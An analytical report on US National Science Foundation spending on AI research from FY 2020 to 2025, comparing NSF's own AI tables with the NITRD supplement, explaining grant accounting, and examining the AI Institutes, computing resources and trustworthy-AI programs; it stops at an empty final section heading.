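# US National Science Foundation spending on AI research, fiscal years 2020 to 2025

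## How NSF arrives at a figure for AI spending

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent federal agency that funds basic research and education in non-medical science and engineering. It does no research in-house. About 80% of its research and education money goes to colleges, universities and academic consortia, according to *The National Science Foundation*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Harris, 2021). NSF is also the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science and mathematics, so its grants support much of the artificial intelligence (AI) research at American universities. The government publishes two official series of annual figures for NSF's AI spending, and the figures differ between them.

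NSF funds research through directorates that each cover a broad field. Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) is the closest to AI. Others cover fields such as biology, engineering and the geosciences, and in 2022 NSF added one for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). Researchers submit proposals, which outside specialists judge on intellectual merit and broader impacts. A program officer then makes a recommendation, and in many cases a division director makes the final decision. In fiscal year (FY) 2021, NSF made 11,344 new competitive awards and funded 26% of proposals, according to its *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023). (The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.) AI spending is hard to count partly because a project that uses machine learning to study crystals might be funded by the mathematics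 and physical sciences directorate without going through CISE.

### From request to actual

To interpret a federal budget figure, a reader needs to know its stage in the budget process. For FY 2025, the President requested $10,183 million for NSF as a whole, a proposal that NSF printed in the volume it sends to Congress each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, Congress then passed a series of stopgap measures and finally a full-year act, which the President signed on 15 March 2025 and which held appropriations at the FY 2024 level. The enacted total was $8,826 million.

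NSF next divides the money Congress has provided, and the result is the current plan. For FY 2025 the plan has the same total as the enacted sum but divides it slightly differently. Congress had included $234 million for building large facilities, which NSF could not spend because an emergency designation in March 2025 left it out. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) shows $23.4 million for construction in the current plan, and the research and education lines are smaller than the enacted ones by the same amount.

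The last stage is the actual, the amount an agency reports after the fiscal year has closed. FY 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, but the main tables in the April 2026 budget request still give a current plan for that year rather than an actual.

AI funding goes through the same stages, but the figures are scattered across documents. NSF publishes its own AI table in its annual budget request. The FY 2026 edition lists a current plan for FY 2024, "TBD" for FY 2025 and a request for FY 2026. The other series appears in a yearly supplement to the President's budget. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) lists an actual figure for FY 2023, an enacted figure for FY 2024 and a request for FY 2025. Because these appear in a single column, readers can easily forget that the first describes a closed year and the last is a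 proposal.

In the supplement, "actual" means the final budget authority available for the year, which is permission to commit money. The money can be paid out much later, since a university may spend an award at any time during the award period.

### No account for AI

Congress funds NSF through a handful of accounts, none of which is specific to AI. In FY 2025 the largest were Research and Related Activities ($7,176.5 million) and STEM Education ($1,172 million). The rest cover construction, running costs, the inspector general and the governing board. Congress also directs money to particular programs through explanatory statements, the documents that accompany a spending bill, but no appropriation sets NSF's AI total.

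Each NSF directorate labels part of its spending as AI, and NSF adds these amounts to get the total in its AI table. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's FY 2026 request, breaks down the FY 2024 current plan of $635.65 million. CISE accounts for $342.18 million, a little over half. Engineering has $77.80 million, mathematics and physical sciences $73.07 million, TIP $72.23 million, education $35.00 million, biology $20.00 million, the social sciences $12.42 million and the geosciences $1.95 million. The remaining $1.00 million comes from a cross-agency budget line.

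The chapter describes AI broadly, including deep learning, computer vision, robotics, semiconductors for efficient AI, research on teaching, access to computing, and programs for small businesses. But the table comes with no rule for borderline cases. For example, if a geologist's grant pays for three years of fieldwork and one student who trains a neural network on the results, the published material does not show whether NSF would count all of the grant, part of it, or none.

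Some of the entries look more like round estimates than sums of individual grants. Biology has $20.00 million in the FY 2024 plan and $50.00 million in the FY 2026 request, and Education has $35.00 million in both. The AI request for FY 2027, $655.23 million, is the same as the FY 2026 request. Requests have to be targets, because NSF has not yet picked the grants. A round number in a current plan is a little more surprising, though it doesn't prove that the figure is an estimate.

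NSF warns in a note to the table that "funding displayed may have overlap with other topics and programs." NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* lists the AI total beside a biotechnology total of $353.73 million in the FY 2024 current plan, and a grant for AI-designed proteins could plausibly belong to both. Adding the topics together could therefore count the same money twice, and subtracting AI from NSF's budget could remove money that also belongs to other topics. Because a grant can carry the AI label without losing any other, the AI total can also rise when staff apply the label more generously, even if NSF funds the same projects.

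### The second series: core AI and AI crosscut

The supplement comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates federal research on computing and dates from a 1991 act on high-performance computing. The program reports to Congress every year and sorts each agency's spending into categories such as cybersecurity, robotics or large-scale data management.

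AI had no category of its own until the FY 2020 budget. In 2019 Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", required a standard way of accounting for AI research across the government, and NITRD worked with the agencies to create one. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 then required consistent reporting by law and extended it to the National AI Research Institutes, the university centres that NSF leads. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021) was the first edition to meet this requirement, and its figures go back to actual spending in FY 2020.

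A new category could not capture everything, because plenty of AI work already sat under other headings. The supplement therefore has two kinds of AI money:

- Core AI is spending whose main emphasis is AI. The examples include machine learning, general methods for machine vision, algorithms for computational linguistics, and security problems peculiar to AI, such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals.
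- AI crosscut is AI spending whose main emphasis lies elsewhere, so that it stays in another category. Robots are the plainest example. Others are data management, broad questions of human-machine interaction, and general cybersecurity research.

The distinction between core AI and crosscut can split a single field. A chip optimised for neural networks is core AI, while general neuromorphic computing (hardware loosely modelled on the brain) is crosscut. NSF's own table doesn't separate the two categories and gives one number per directorate. The chapter's description of AI research groups robotics with machine learning.

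### Three totals for FY 2023

The figure for NSF's AI spending in a given year depends on whether it covers only core AI or also includes AI crosscut money in other categories. For FY 2023, the National Science and Technology Council lists an actual figure of $537.7 million for core AI. Eleven other categories hold another $235.3 million, with amounts ranging from $46.3 million under large-scale data management and $27.4 million under robotics down to $3.3 million under electronics. The total is $773.0 million.

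A separate row lists another $24.5 million of supplemental funding, which Congress provides on top of the regular appropriation. All of the $24.5 million is core AI. NSF received an unusually large amount of supplemental funding in FY 2023, $1,037.66 million across the whole agency, through a disaster relief act.

One table gives three possible totals for NSF's AI funding in the same year. Research on AI itself comes to $537.7 million, and all regular AI funding comes to $773.0 million. Adding the supplemental row brings the AI funding available from every source to $797.5 million, 48% more than the first figure. The middle figure is probably the best default because it covers the widest range of AI work without one-off money, but a writer who uses it has to use the same measure for every other year.

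For FY 2024, the supplement lists $602.6 million for AI, including $400.1 million for core AI. NSF's own table lists $635.65 million, which is $33.05 million, or about 5%, higher. Neither table includes a reconciliation of the two figures.

Timing may explain some of the difference between the two figures. The supplement, dated November 2024, gives an enacted figure, while NSF's is a current plan from a later volume. Scope may explain the rest. The supplement counts information technology research and development in categories that all agencies share, while NSF's table is organized by directorate and includes whatever each one regards as AI.

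A 5% gap would be tolerable if people kept to one series, but mixing series can make a fall in spending look like a rise. Someone who takes core AI for FY 2023 from the supplement and the FY 2024 total from NSF's table will report a rise of about $98 million, although core AI fell by $137.6 million between those years in the supplement.

### How a grant of several years counts

NSF's research grants last about three years on average, and the type of grant determines which years' figures include the money. NSF commits the full sum of a standard grant at the outset, so all of it counts toward the first fiscal year. With a continuing grant, NSF commits enough for an initial period, usually a year, and adds instalments later, each counted in the fiscal year in which NSF releases it.

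NSF's award policy supports this. Under *Chapter VI* of NSF's policy guide, which covers awards, each instalment of a continuing grant depends on satisfactory progress, an approved annual report and the availability of funds. NSF may cut an instalment below the promised level, with written justification, but describes such cuts as rare. The chapter does not state that a standard grant falls wholly in one year, but its rules imply it. Beyond the original award, a project can receive more money only through a renewal, a supplement or the instalments of a continuing grant or cooperative agreement. A standard grant has no instalments, so the original award must contain the whole sum.

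To see how this affects an annual total, suppose a directorate starts ten three-year AI projects every year, each worth $600,000 and funded by a continuing grant. Thirty projects are running at any time, at $200,000 a year each, so the directorate reports $6 million a year. It then switches to standard grants for new projects but keeps paying the remaining instalments on the old ones.

| Year | New standard grants ($ million) | Instalments on continuing grants ($ million) | Reported AI spending ($ million) |
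|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| First year after | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Second year after | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Third year after | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Reported spending rises by two thirds and then falls back, even though the same people are doing the same work on the same thirty projects throughout. If the directorate's budget cannot grow, the number of projects falls instead. After paying $4 million in instalments on existing grants, the directorate has $2 million left, which is enough for ten new continuing grants but only three standard ones.

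The mix of standard and continuing grants changes over time. NSF reported at the time that new standard grants rose from 23% of its funds in FY 2005 to 35% in FY 2012, while instalments and supplements on continuing grants fell from 29% to 22%. The change in FY 2025 was much more abrupt. NSF cut the number of new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100 and paid out later years of some existing ones early, a practice known as forward funding, according to Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*, a summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*. Total spending stayed close to the 2024 level, at about $8.17 billion, but the Association of American Universities puts the number of awards at about 8,650, down from an average of 11,380 a year from FY 2021 to FY 2024.

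People disagree about why NSF shifted toward forward funding. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal research grants, accepts that forward funding can be prudent but thinks the speed of the change was probably meant to cut the number of awards while spending appeared to hold steady. An unnamed NSF employee said in the *Science* analysis that the agency wanted fewer future obligations in case the President's proposed budget cut went through. The motive hardly matters for the AI figure, which depends on how many of those grants carried the AI label. These counts don't show that, because they cover NSF as a whole.

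## What the figures show from 2020 to 2025

In NSF's own AI table, spending rose from $465.21 million in FY 2019 to $701.78 million in FY 2021, then fell to $635.65 million by FY 2024 before rising to $965.18 million in FY 2025. The first two figures are actuals and the last two are current plans. The table below compares them with the President's requests and with the AI total in the NITRD supplement, which combines core AI and AI crosscut and excludes supplemental appropriations. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

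| Fiscal year | Request (NSF AI table) | Latest outcome (NSF AI table) | NITRD total for AI | Outcome in NSF AI table as share of NSF's appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | gap | 465.21 (actual) | gap (core AI alone: 234.96, actual) | 5.8% |
| 2020 | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| 2021 | 868.09 | 701.78 (actual) | gap | 7.7% |
| 2022 | 734 | gap | gap | gap |
| 2023 | 734.41 | gap | 773.0 (actual) | gap |
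| 2024 | gap | 635.65 (current plan) | 602.6 (enacted) | 7.0% |
| 2025 | gap | 965.18 (current plan) | gap | 10.9% |

Each edition of the AI table gives figures for an earlier year and the coming one, and marks the year in between "TBD", which does not mean that spending was zero. NSF's *FY 2022 Budget Request to Congress* (2021) explains in a note to its main table that amounts below the account level were not available for FY 2021 when the volume went to print. The outcome for a given year should therefore appear in the request two years later, so the outcomes for FY 2020, FY 2022 and FY 2023 should be in the requests for FY 2022, FY 2024 and FY 2025. SCSP (2024), an American think tank, had similar trouble tracing five years of federal AI funding, which it blamed on the lack of standardized, timely and accurate reporting.

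NSF spending on AI in FY 2020 may have been about $612 million. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the FY 2022 request would raise AI funding by 20% to $734 million, which implies a base of about $612 million, between the actuals for FY 2019 and FY 2021. But the request makes comparisons with both FY 2020 and FY 2021, so the base could be an early estimate for FY 2021, and the figure is too uncertain for the table.

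### Requests and outcomes up to FY 2023

FY 2021 is the only year with both a request and an outcome in the same series. NSF requested $868.09 million for AI that year, 87% more than the actual FY 2019 amount, even though the President wanted to cut NSF's total budget to $7,741 million. Congress instead raised NSF's regular budget to $8,487 million, but AI spending was still $166 million (19%) below the request.

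The shortfall was uneven. Biology had asked for $38.09 million and reported $20.00 million, while mathematics and physical sciences reported $110.63 million, well above its request of $87.34 million. Most of the gap was in computing and engineering. The request gave those two directorates $684.63 million. Together with TIP they reported $516.65 million. (TIP did not exist in FY 2021, but NSF later restated that year's figures as if it had.)

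Even so, actual spending was 51% higher in FY 2021 than in FY 2019. Some of the growth was certainly real, since NSF funded 14 AI Institutes in FY 2020 and FY 2021, but some probably came from labelling more projects as AI. The education directorate reported no AI spending in FY 2019, when its budget was over $900 million, but reported $29.04 million two years later. It's hard to believe that none of its earlier projects involved AI. The mathematics and physical sciences figure rose from $23.52 million to $110.63 million over the same two years, which is fast for any field.

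The FY 2019 figures for biology are inconsistent. NSF's *Summary Tables* list $15.00 million of core AI under the NITRD categories, but the AI table in the same budget request, which should be broader, lists only $12.53 million. At least one of these figures is therefore inexact.

The usual account is that NSF's AI spending rose from about $500 million to over $700 million. Those figures best match the actuals for FY 2019 and FY 2021. If they come from those years, they describe two years of growth that ended in September 2021. The FY 2022 and FY 2023 requests, which are the same to the nearest million, were also over $700 million, as was the NITRD total for FY 2023.

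### The fall in FY 2024

The NITRD total fell 22%, from $773.0 million in FY 2023 to $602.6 million in FY 2024. Core AI fell 26% and accounted for $137.6 million of the $170.4 million decrease. The AI crosscut fell about 14%.

NSF's total budget also shrank that year if the FY 2023 supplement is counted. The regular appropriation for FY 2023 was $8,838.85 million, and the disaster relief act added a supplement of $1,037.66 million. The FY 2024 appropriation of $9,060 million was 8% below the sum of the two, but 2.5% above the regular appropriation. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* web page puts FY 2024 at 5.0% below the "FY 2023 base appropriation". That base includes $700 million of the supplement, according to AAU's *FY24 NSF Funding Table* (2024).

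The same split may affect the AI figure. The NITRD supplement lists only $24.5 million of FY 2023 supplemental money for AI. That is 2.4% of the whole disaster relief sum but 7.3% of the roughly $338 million outside NSF's base, which is closer to the 7% or 8% of its budget that NSF spends on AI. So the supplemental row may cover only the $338 million, and the $773.0 million may already include some of the $700 million.

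Even on that reading, the end of the one-off money can explain only part of the fall. If AI spending had shrunk in proportion to NSF's whole budget, including all the supplemental money, it would have fallen by about $64 million. In proportion to NSF's base budget, it would have fallen by $39 million. That leaves more than $100 million to explain. The most likely reasons are a change in priorities, an unusually high FY 2023, and the difference between an enacted estimate and an actual figure. NSF had planned to start seven new AI Institutes in FY 2023, which may have raised that year's total.

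NSF's own table also shows some decline, though over a longer period. The FY 2024 plan is 9% below the FY 2021 actual. More than half of the difference comes from mathematics and physical sciences, which fell from $110.63 million to $73.07 million, while CISE barely changed.

The decline is steeper after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 22% from FY 2019 to FY 2024, and by about 26% from FY 2019 to FY 2025. In FY 2019 dollars, the AI total rose from $465 million in FY 2019 to about $670 million in FY 2021, fell to about $520 million in FY 2024, and rose to about $770 million in FY 2025. The FY 2024 total was therefore only 12% higher in real terms than the FY 2019 total.

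### The jump in FY 2025

The FY 2025 plan is $329.53 million (52%) higher than the FY 2024 plan. NSF's appropriation didn't grow, so AI's share of it rose from 7.0% to 10.9%.

Unspent money from earlier years can't have paid for the whole rise. The research account began FY 2025 with $132.90 million left over and the education account with $80.39 million. Together, these amounts are less than the increase in AI spending alone, and they had to cover every field.

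The AI chapter in NSF's FY 2027 request gives only a total, whereas earlier editions included a breakdown by directorate. The data tables at the end of the volume divide spending into basic research, applied research, facilities and education, with no line for AI. TIP's chapter does give an amount for AI, which rose 57%, from $72.23 million in FY 2024 to $113.27 million in FY 2025. AI spending in the rest of NSF therefore grew at about the same rate, rising 51% from $563.42 million to $851.91 million. The request does not show how that increase of almost $290 million was divided among the other directorates.

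Spending on some other topics also rose. The table compares the main research topics in NSF's summary tables, in millions of dollars. The topics overlap.

| Topic | FY 2024 current plan | FY 2025 current plan | Change | Request for FY 2026 and again for FY 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 635.65 | 965.18 | +52% | 655.23 |
| Quantum information science | 230.15 | 365.46 | +59% | 231.15 |
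| Biotechnology | 353.73 | 412.95 | +17% | 248.59 |
| Advanced manufacturing, materials and microelectronics | 453.19 | 578.88 | +28% | 175.85 |
| Nanotechnology | 362.55 | 403.91 | +11% | 131.13 |
| All networking and information technology (NITRD) | 1,765.81 | 1,961.80 | +11% | 821.34 |

One explanation is that NSF actually moved money into AI. The Administration had made AI and quantum science priorities, and reported funding for those two topics rose fastest. Quantum research is a fairly distinct field, so other work is probably harder to relabel as quantum than as AI. Its 59% rise is therefore some evidence that the increases were not only relabeling.

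If NSF moved money from other topics, the most likely sources are clean energy technology and global change research, for which it listed $439.15 million and $771.83 million in the FY 2024 plan. The summary of priorities in the FY 2027 request shows the topics that gained in FY 2025 but leaves out these two. The request's AI chapter, which deals with plans for FY 2027, does not name any new FY 2025 program that could account for a third of a billion dollars.

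The second explanation is that NSF counted a broader range of work as AI. The stronger evidence for this is timing. NSF first published the FY 2025 figure in April 2026, half a year after the fiscal year ended. By then AI was one of its two "Frontier Initiatives", NSF's name for the areas of highest strategic importance, so staff had a good reason to count borderline projects as AI. The change in wording is weak evidence by itself. The FY 2027 request describes the topic as AI "including machine learning, autonomy, and related foci", and "related foci" could cover a lot, but NSF's FY 2026 chapter already included robotics and "smart and autonomous systems", and the FY 2021 request had similar language.

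NSF's AI funding rose by $329.53 million, but funding for all of its networking and information technology research rose by only $195.99 million. Most AI work falls inside that total. In FY 2024, every directorate except education reported more for information technology than for AI. Unless a large amount of the new AI money lies outside computing, about $134 million of the increase must have replaced other computing research or be the same research under a new label. CISE could hardly have increased its AI funding any other way, because its budget fell from $996.40 million in FY 2020 to $932.72 million in the FY 2025 plan.

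The third explanation is forward funding, which NSF used much more in FY 2025 while it made fewer new awards. In FY 2020 NSF made 9,600 research grants that averaged $196,600 a year for 2.9 years, for a full value of about $5.5 billion. For FY 2025 it estimates 5,800 grants at $192,400 a year for 3.0 years, or about $3.3 billion. The research budget grew even though NSF made far fewer grants of about the same size and length, as one would expect if much of the money went to later years of existing grants or to the full cost of new ones.

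But up-front payment can't raise AI's share by itself. If NSF had a fixed budget and began to pay for every grant in every field at the start, it would fund fewer grants, and AI would keep roughly the same share of the money. For up-front payment to explain the 52% rise in the AI total, NSF must have used it much more often for AI grants than for others. It may have done so, because an agency that expects a budget cut has reason to protect its priorities first, but the published figures don't divide AI awards by type.

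The documents show that AI's share grew within a flat budget, and that the growth went well beyond TIP. The computing totals make some displacement or relabelling very likely. How the $330 million divides between the two is conjecture, as is whether up-front payment affected AI in particular. Relabelling probably accounts for a substantial part, because a 52% increase in real AI research in a single year, with fewer new grants, would have required a very sharp change in what NSF funds. The FY 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence that university AI researchers had 52% more to spend.

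### The requests for FY 2026 and FY 2027

The President requested $655.23 million for AI for each of FY 2026 and FY 2027, which is 3% above the FY 2024 plan and 32% below the FY 2025 plan. The request looked like a small increase when NSF published it for FY 2026, because FY 2024 was the latest year in the table, but a year later the same amount looks like a large cut compared with FY 2025.

The FY 2027 figure seems to be carried over from the FY 2026 request. All six topics in the table above have the same request in both years, to the nearest $10,000. The total also stayed the same even though NSF plans to close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences in FY 2027. The FY 2026 request had included $15.00 million for AI in that directorate, although NSF does intend to move some of the directorate's continuing grants elsewhere.

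Both requests would protect AI spending while cutting NSF's total budget by more than half. For FY 2026 the President asked for $3,903.15 million for the agency, of which AI would have been 17%. CISE, the main computing directorate, would have kept $284.54 million for AI out of a total budget of about $346 million. That would have classified 82% of its budget as AI, compared with roughly a third in FY 2024. The AI figure for the geosciences directorate would have risen from about $2 million to $24 million, despite deep cuts to the directorate overall.

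Congress rejected the proposed cut and gave NSF $8,750 million in the FY 2026 appropriations act (Division A of Public Law 119-74, as cited by the House Science Committee, 2026). This was more than twice the request and 1% less than in FY 2025. The research account stayed at $7,176.5 million, while STEM education fell by a fifth to $938.25 million. NSF's April 2026 table still lists FY 2026 AI spending as "TBD". If AI kept its FY 2025 share of the budget, it would receive about $957 million. If NSF spent only what the President requested for AI, that share would fall to 7.5%, close to its FY 2024 level.

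## What the money pays for: institutes, computing and trustworthy AI

A little over half of the AI money in NSF's FY 2024 plan goes to its computing directorate, CISE. The table shows AI funding for each directorate over time, in millions of dollars.

| Directorate | FY 2019 actual | FY 2021 actual | FY 2024 current plan | Share in FY 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (CISE) | 297.00 | 344.00 | 342.18 | 54% |
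| Engineering | 119.92 | 85.86 | 77.80 | 12% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 23.52 | 110.63 | 73.07 | 11% |
| Technology and partnerships (TIP) | did not exist | 86.79 | 72.23 | 11% |
| Education | 0 | 29.04 | 35.00 | 6% |
| Biology | 12.53 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 3% |
| Social sciences | 12.25 | 15.06 | 12.42 | 2% |
| Geosciences and other | 0 | 10.40 | 2.95 | under 1% |
| Total | 465.21 | 701.78 | 635.65 | |

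AI spending outside CISE grew much faster than spending inside it and accounted for about three quarters of the increase between FY 2019 and FY 2024. Engineering's decline is hard to interpret because some programs listed under TIP in the restated FY 2021 figures may have belonged to engineering in FY 2019.

Most of the money probably goes to ordinary research grants. Of the $602.6 million in the NITRD supplement for FY 2024, the AI Institutes received $52.3 million and AI-labelled computing infrastructure received $17.9 million. That leaves about $532 million, or 88%, for research grants, education, fellowships, small-business awards and other spending. NSF doesn't publish a breakdown of this remainder, but it expected research grants to make up 5,800 of its 7,400 competitive awards across all fields in FY 2025.

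Some of these grants come from programs that NSF runs with a partner. In FY 2020, NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, funded two five-year projects on the mathematics of deep learning, according to NSF's FY 2023 budget request. More than a dozen smaller projects on the same subject followed. Within NSF, the computing directorate (CISE) and the engineering directorate also share a robotics program.

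### The AI Institutes

The National AI Research Institutes are NSF's flagship AI program. Each institute brings together several universities to work on a theme, such as machine-learning theory, wireless networks or classroom teaching. NSF expected each one to receive up to $20 million over five years, or about $4 million a year. That is roughly the yearly cost of 21 average NSF research grants.

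NSF pays for only part of the program. The National Science and Technology Council's *Appendix B* (2024) lists 25 institutes and their funders. NSF alone paid for eight and shared the cost of twelve with other agencies or companies. For example, Intel helped fund two institutes on optimization, and Amazon and Google helped fund one on care for older adults. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) paid for the remaining five.

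The main supplement shows what each agency contributed, in millions of dollars. Company money is not included.

| Agency | FY 2023 actual | FY 2024 enacted | FY 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 64.4 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| USDA | 40.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Department of Defense | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Department of Education | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 4.7 | 1.3 | none |
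| All agencies | 118.5 | 69.0 | 72.3 |
| NSF's part as a share of its AI total | 8.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% |

The all-agency total fell by 42% in FY 2024, mostly because of when USDA made its payments. USDA gave each of its five institutes $8.0 million in FY 2023, twice the yearly average for an institute, and then planned no payments for three of them in FY 2024. This accounts for $32 million of the $49.5 million drop.

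NSF seems to spread its payments more evenly, probably in yearly instalments. Six institutes with NSF funding started in 2023, and together they could receive up to $120 million over their lifetimes. NSF already had 14 others to support, yet it spent only $64.4 million on institutes that year.

Announcements usually give the total over all years of an award. A figure of "$500 million" for the program matches 25 institutes at $20 million each, spread over several years and several funders. The $100 million that NSF announced in July 2025 is similar. According to NSF AIVO (2025), the coordinating hub for the institutes, NSF is investing this money with Capital One and Intel to support five institutes and the hub itself. Three of the institutes date from 2020 and are getting new awards, while the other two, led by Brown and Cornell, are new. If the awards last five years like the earlier ones,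 they come to about $20 million a year, or 2% of NSF's FY 2025 plan for AI. Comparing the full $100 million with that one-year plan would give 10%.

In its FY 2027 request, NSF estimates that 22 AI institutes received $41 million from sources other than NSF in 2025. If NSF spent about the $61.9 million it had requested for that year, other funders covered roughly 40% of the program's cost. NSF AIVO counts 29 institutes because it includes the five that USDA funds and the two new ones.

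### Supercomputers and the National AI Research Resource

AI research needs a lot of computing, but NSF does not count most of its supercomputer spending as AI spending. The National Science and Technology Council reports that NSF spent $255.7 million on high-capability computing infrastructure and its applications in FY 2023 and labelled $23.0 million of that as AI. For FY 2024, the AI part was $17.9 million of $198.9 million.

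The main reason is that researchers in every field share these machines. Frontera, a supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin, came online in 2019 as the fifth fastest in the world. NSF's FY 2021 request mentions it under AI, but describes NSF's advanced computing systems as serving "all areas of science and engineering". A machine like this therefore belongs under infrastructure in the NITRD supplement, and only part of its cost counts toward the AI crosscut.

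That portion looks like an estimate. The $23.0 million is almost exactly 9% of $255.7 million. In all eleven categories for which NSF reported AI crosscut money in FY 2023, the AI part matches a whole-number percentage of the category once rounded, including 52% of robotics, 24% of large-scale data management and 21% of cybersecurity. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. NSF probably estimates what percentage of each category is AI and multiplies, even for a year that the supplement labels "actual". Changing the estimate for computing infrastructure by one percentage point would move the AI total by about $2.6 million.

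NSF is building a Leadership-Class Computing Facility, for which it requested $81.45 million in FY 2027. The AI figures leave this money out because it comes from the account for large construction projects, which has no row in NSF's tables of AI spending by directorate.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is more clearly an AI project. It gives researchers access to computing, data and other tools that their universities may be unable to afford. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026), a news outlet that covers the federal government, reports that NAIRR is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. A new operations center will coordinate the partners and train and support users.

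NSF promised in its FY 2026 request to continue the NAIRR pilot as a "proof of concept", and in its FY 2027 request to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. The AI chapters in both requests omit the pilot's cost and the value of the partners' contributions. Computing time that companies donate is not NSF spending, so NAIRR may give researchers more than its share of the AI budget suggests.

NSF is also helping to pay for AI models through a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. In a newsletter to computing researchers, NSF announced $75 million of its own funding for the project and $77 million from Nvidia. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, leads the project and will develop fully open models for fields such as biology and materials science. NSF's contribution is larger than its yearly spending on all the AI Institutes, but the $75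 million is a total for the whole project, and the newsletter doesn't include yearly amounts.

The funding in these announcements could explain some of the $329.53 million increase in NSF's AI figure for FY 2025. But even if NSF counted its full $75 million for the open models and the entire $100 million for institutes in that year, about $155 million of the increase would be unexplained. The unexplained amount is probably larger, since companies are contributing some of the $100 million and NSF tends to pay institutes in instalments.

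### Trustworthy AI

NSF uses "trustworthy AI" as a broad label for research on the safety, security, robustness, explainability and fairness of AI systems. Neither official spending series reports it separately. The closest category in the NITRD supplement is cybersecurity and privacy, where NSF reported $24.1 million of AI crosscut money in FY 2023. But that category can include the use of AI to defend ordinary computer networks, and it leaves out research on fairness, explainability and most kinds of safety.

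A rough minimum can still come from programs that have trustworthiness as their stated purpose and a published sum:

| Program | Period | Planned total | NSF's part | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | Three years from FY 2019 | $20.0 million | $10.0 million | Amazon |
| Institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography (AI2ES) | From 2020 | Up to $20 million over five years | Up to $20 million | None listed |
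| Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) | From 2023 | Up to $20 million over five years | Up to about $14 million | NIST |

The figure for TRAILS is an inference. TRAILS is the only institute on the 2024 list with NIST as a funder, so NIST's payments of $4.7 million in FY 2023 and $1.3 million in FY 2024 presumably went to it. NSF's share would then be up to $14 million.

NSF's share of the three programs comes to as much as $44 million over about nine years. Two of the programs usually ran at once, and together they cost NSF around $7 million a year, or about 1% of its total AI spending.

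This isn't a strict lower bound, because $20 million is the most an institute can expect to receive. The programs also use "trustworthy" in different senses. AI2ES, led by the University of Oklahoma, aims to make AI weather predictions more accurate and reliable and to communicate their uncertainty to the public. TRAILS, led by the University of Maryland, studies ethics, human rights and governance, and how to involve the public in designing AI systems. Neither institute focuses mainly on the risk that a highly capable AI system might pursue harmful goals.

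NSF's real spending on trustworthy AI is almost certainly well above this minimum, which leaves out several kinds of work:

- Ordinary grants are probably the largest omission. A professor who studies why image classifiers fail on unusual inputs may hold a standard CISE grant with no special program name.
- Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is a program that NSF ran with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. It is the most direct example of an NSF safety program, but the AI chapters for FY 2021, FY 2023, FY 2026 and FY 2027 don't give a sum for it.
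- Other institutes do some relevant work. One at the University of Washington studies safe, real-time control of complex systems, and one at the University of Texas at Austin works on reliable algorithms for safety-critical uses. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also requires the institutes to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI.
- In 2025 NSF awarded planning grants for test beds where researchers can evaluate AI systems in settings such as disaster response and smart transportation. The newsletter that announced them gives no amount.

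The range of possible totals is therefore wide. If 5% of the remaining AI money went to such work, NSF would be spending about $30 million a year more than the minimum, and the published tables would look the same. The official series also contain no estimate of NSF's spending on AI safety, so any percentage for safety has to come from reading and classifying individual grants.

### How NSF's description of the research changed

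In its FY 2021 request, NSF mentioned trustworthy-AI research on safety, security, robustness and explainability, and listed fairness and transparency among its research goals. The FY 2023 request had the longest list of such topics: fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, explainability, safety, security and robustness "across all areas of AI".

The FY 2026 request, which came after a change of administration, kept only explainability and robustness from that list, dropping fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency and safety. It also mentioned the interplay of AI and cybersecurity, and software engineering for reliable AI programs. The FY 2027 request lists "interpretability, control and robustness". Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers, often by examining its internal workings. Among safety researchers, "control" usually refers to ways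 of preventing an AI system from causing harm even if its goals are faulty, but NSF doesn't define the term and could mean something broader.

NSF's description no longer covers the social side of trustworthy AI, but it still includes some technical safety topics. The FY 2027 wording is arguably closer to the concerns of technical safety researchers than the FY 2026 wording, though neither uses the word "safety" for a research topic. NSF says its FY 2027 list follows the White House's AI Action Plan, which suggests that the new terms reflect the Administration's priorities. The terms are weak evidence about spending, since NSF can change the wording of a budget request without changing which proposals it funds.

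Both trustworthy-AI institutes were still on NSF's list of supported centers in FY 2025, but their future is less clear. AI2ES was one of five institutes NSF funded in 2020. The July 2025 announcement included new awards for three of those five but not for AI2ES, though NSF could have extended or renewed it separately. TRAILS should have funding until about 2028 if its award runs for the usual five years, but its focus on ethics and marginalized communities is close to the themes NSF dropped from its description. In 2025, NSF also ended some grants early, and neither AI chapter it has published since shows how many of those grants dealt with trustworthy AI.

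## How the sum compares with other agencies and with industry

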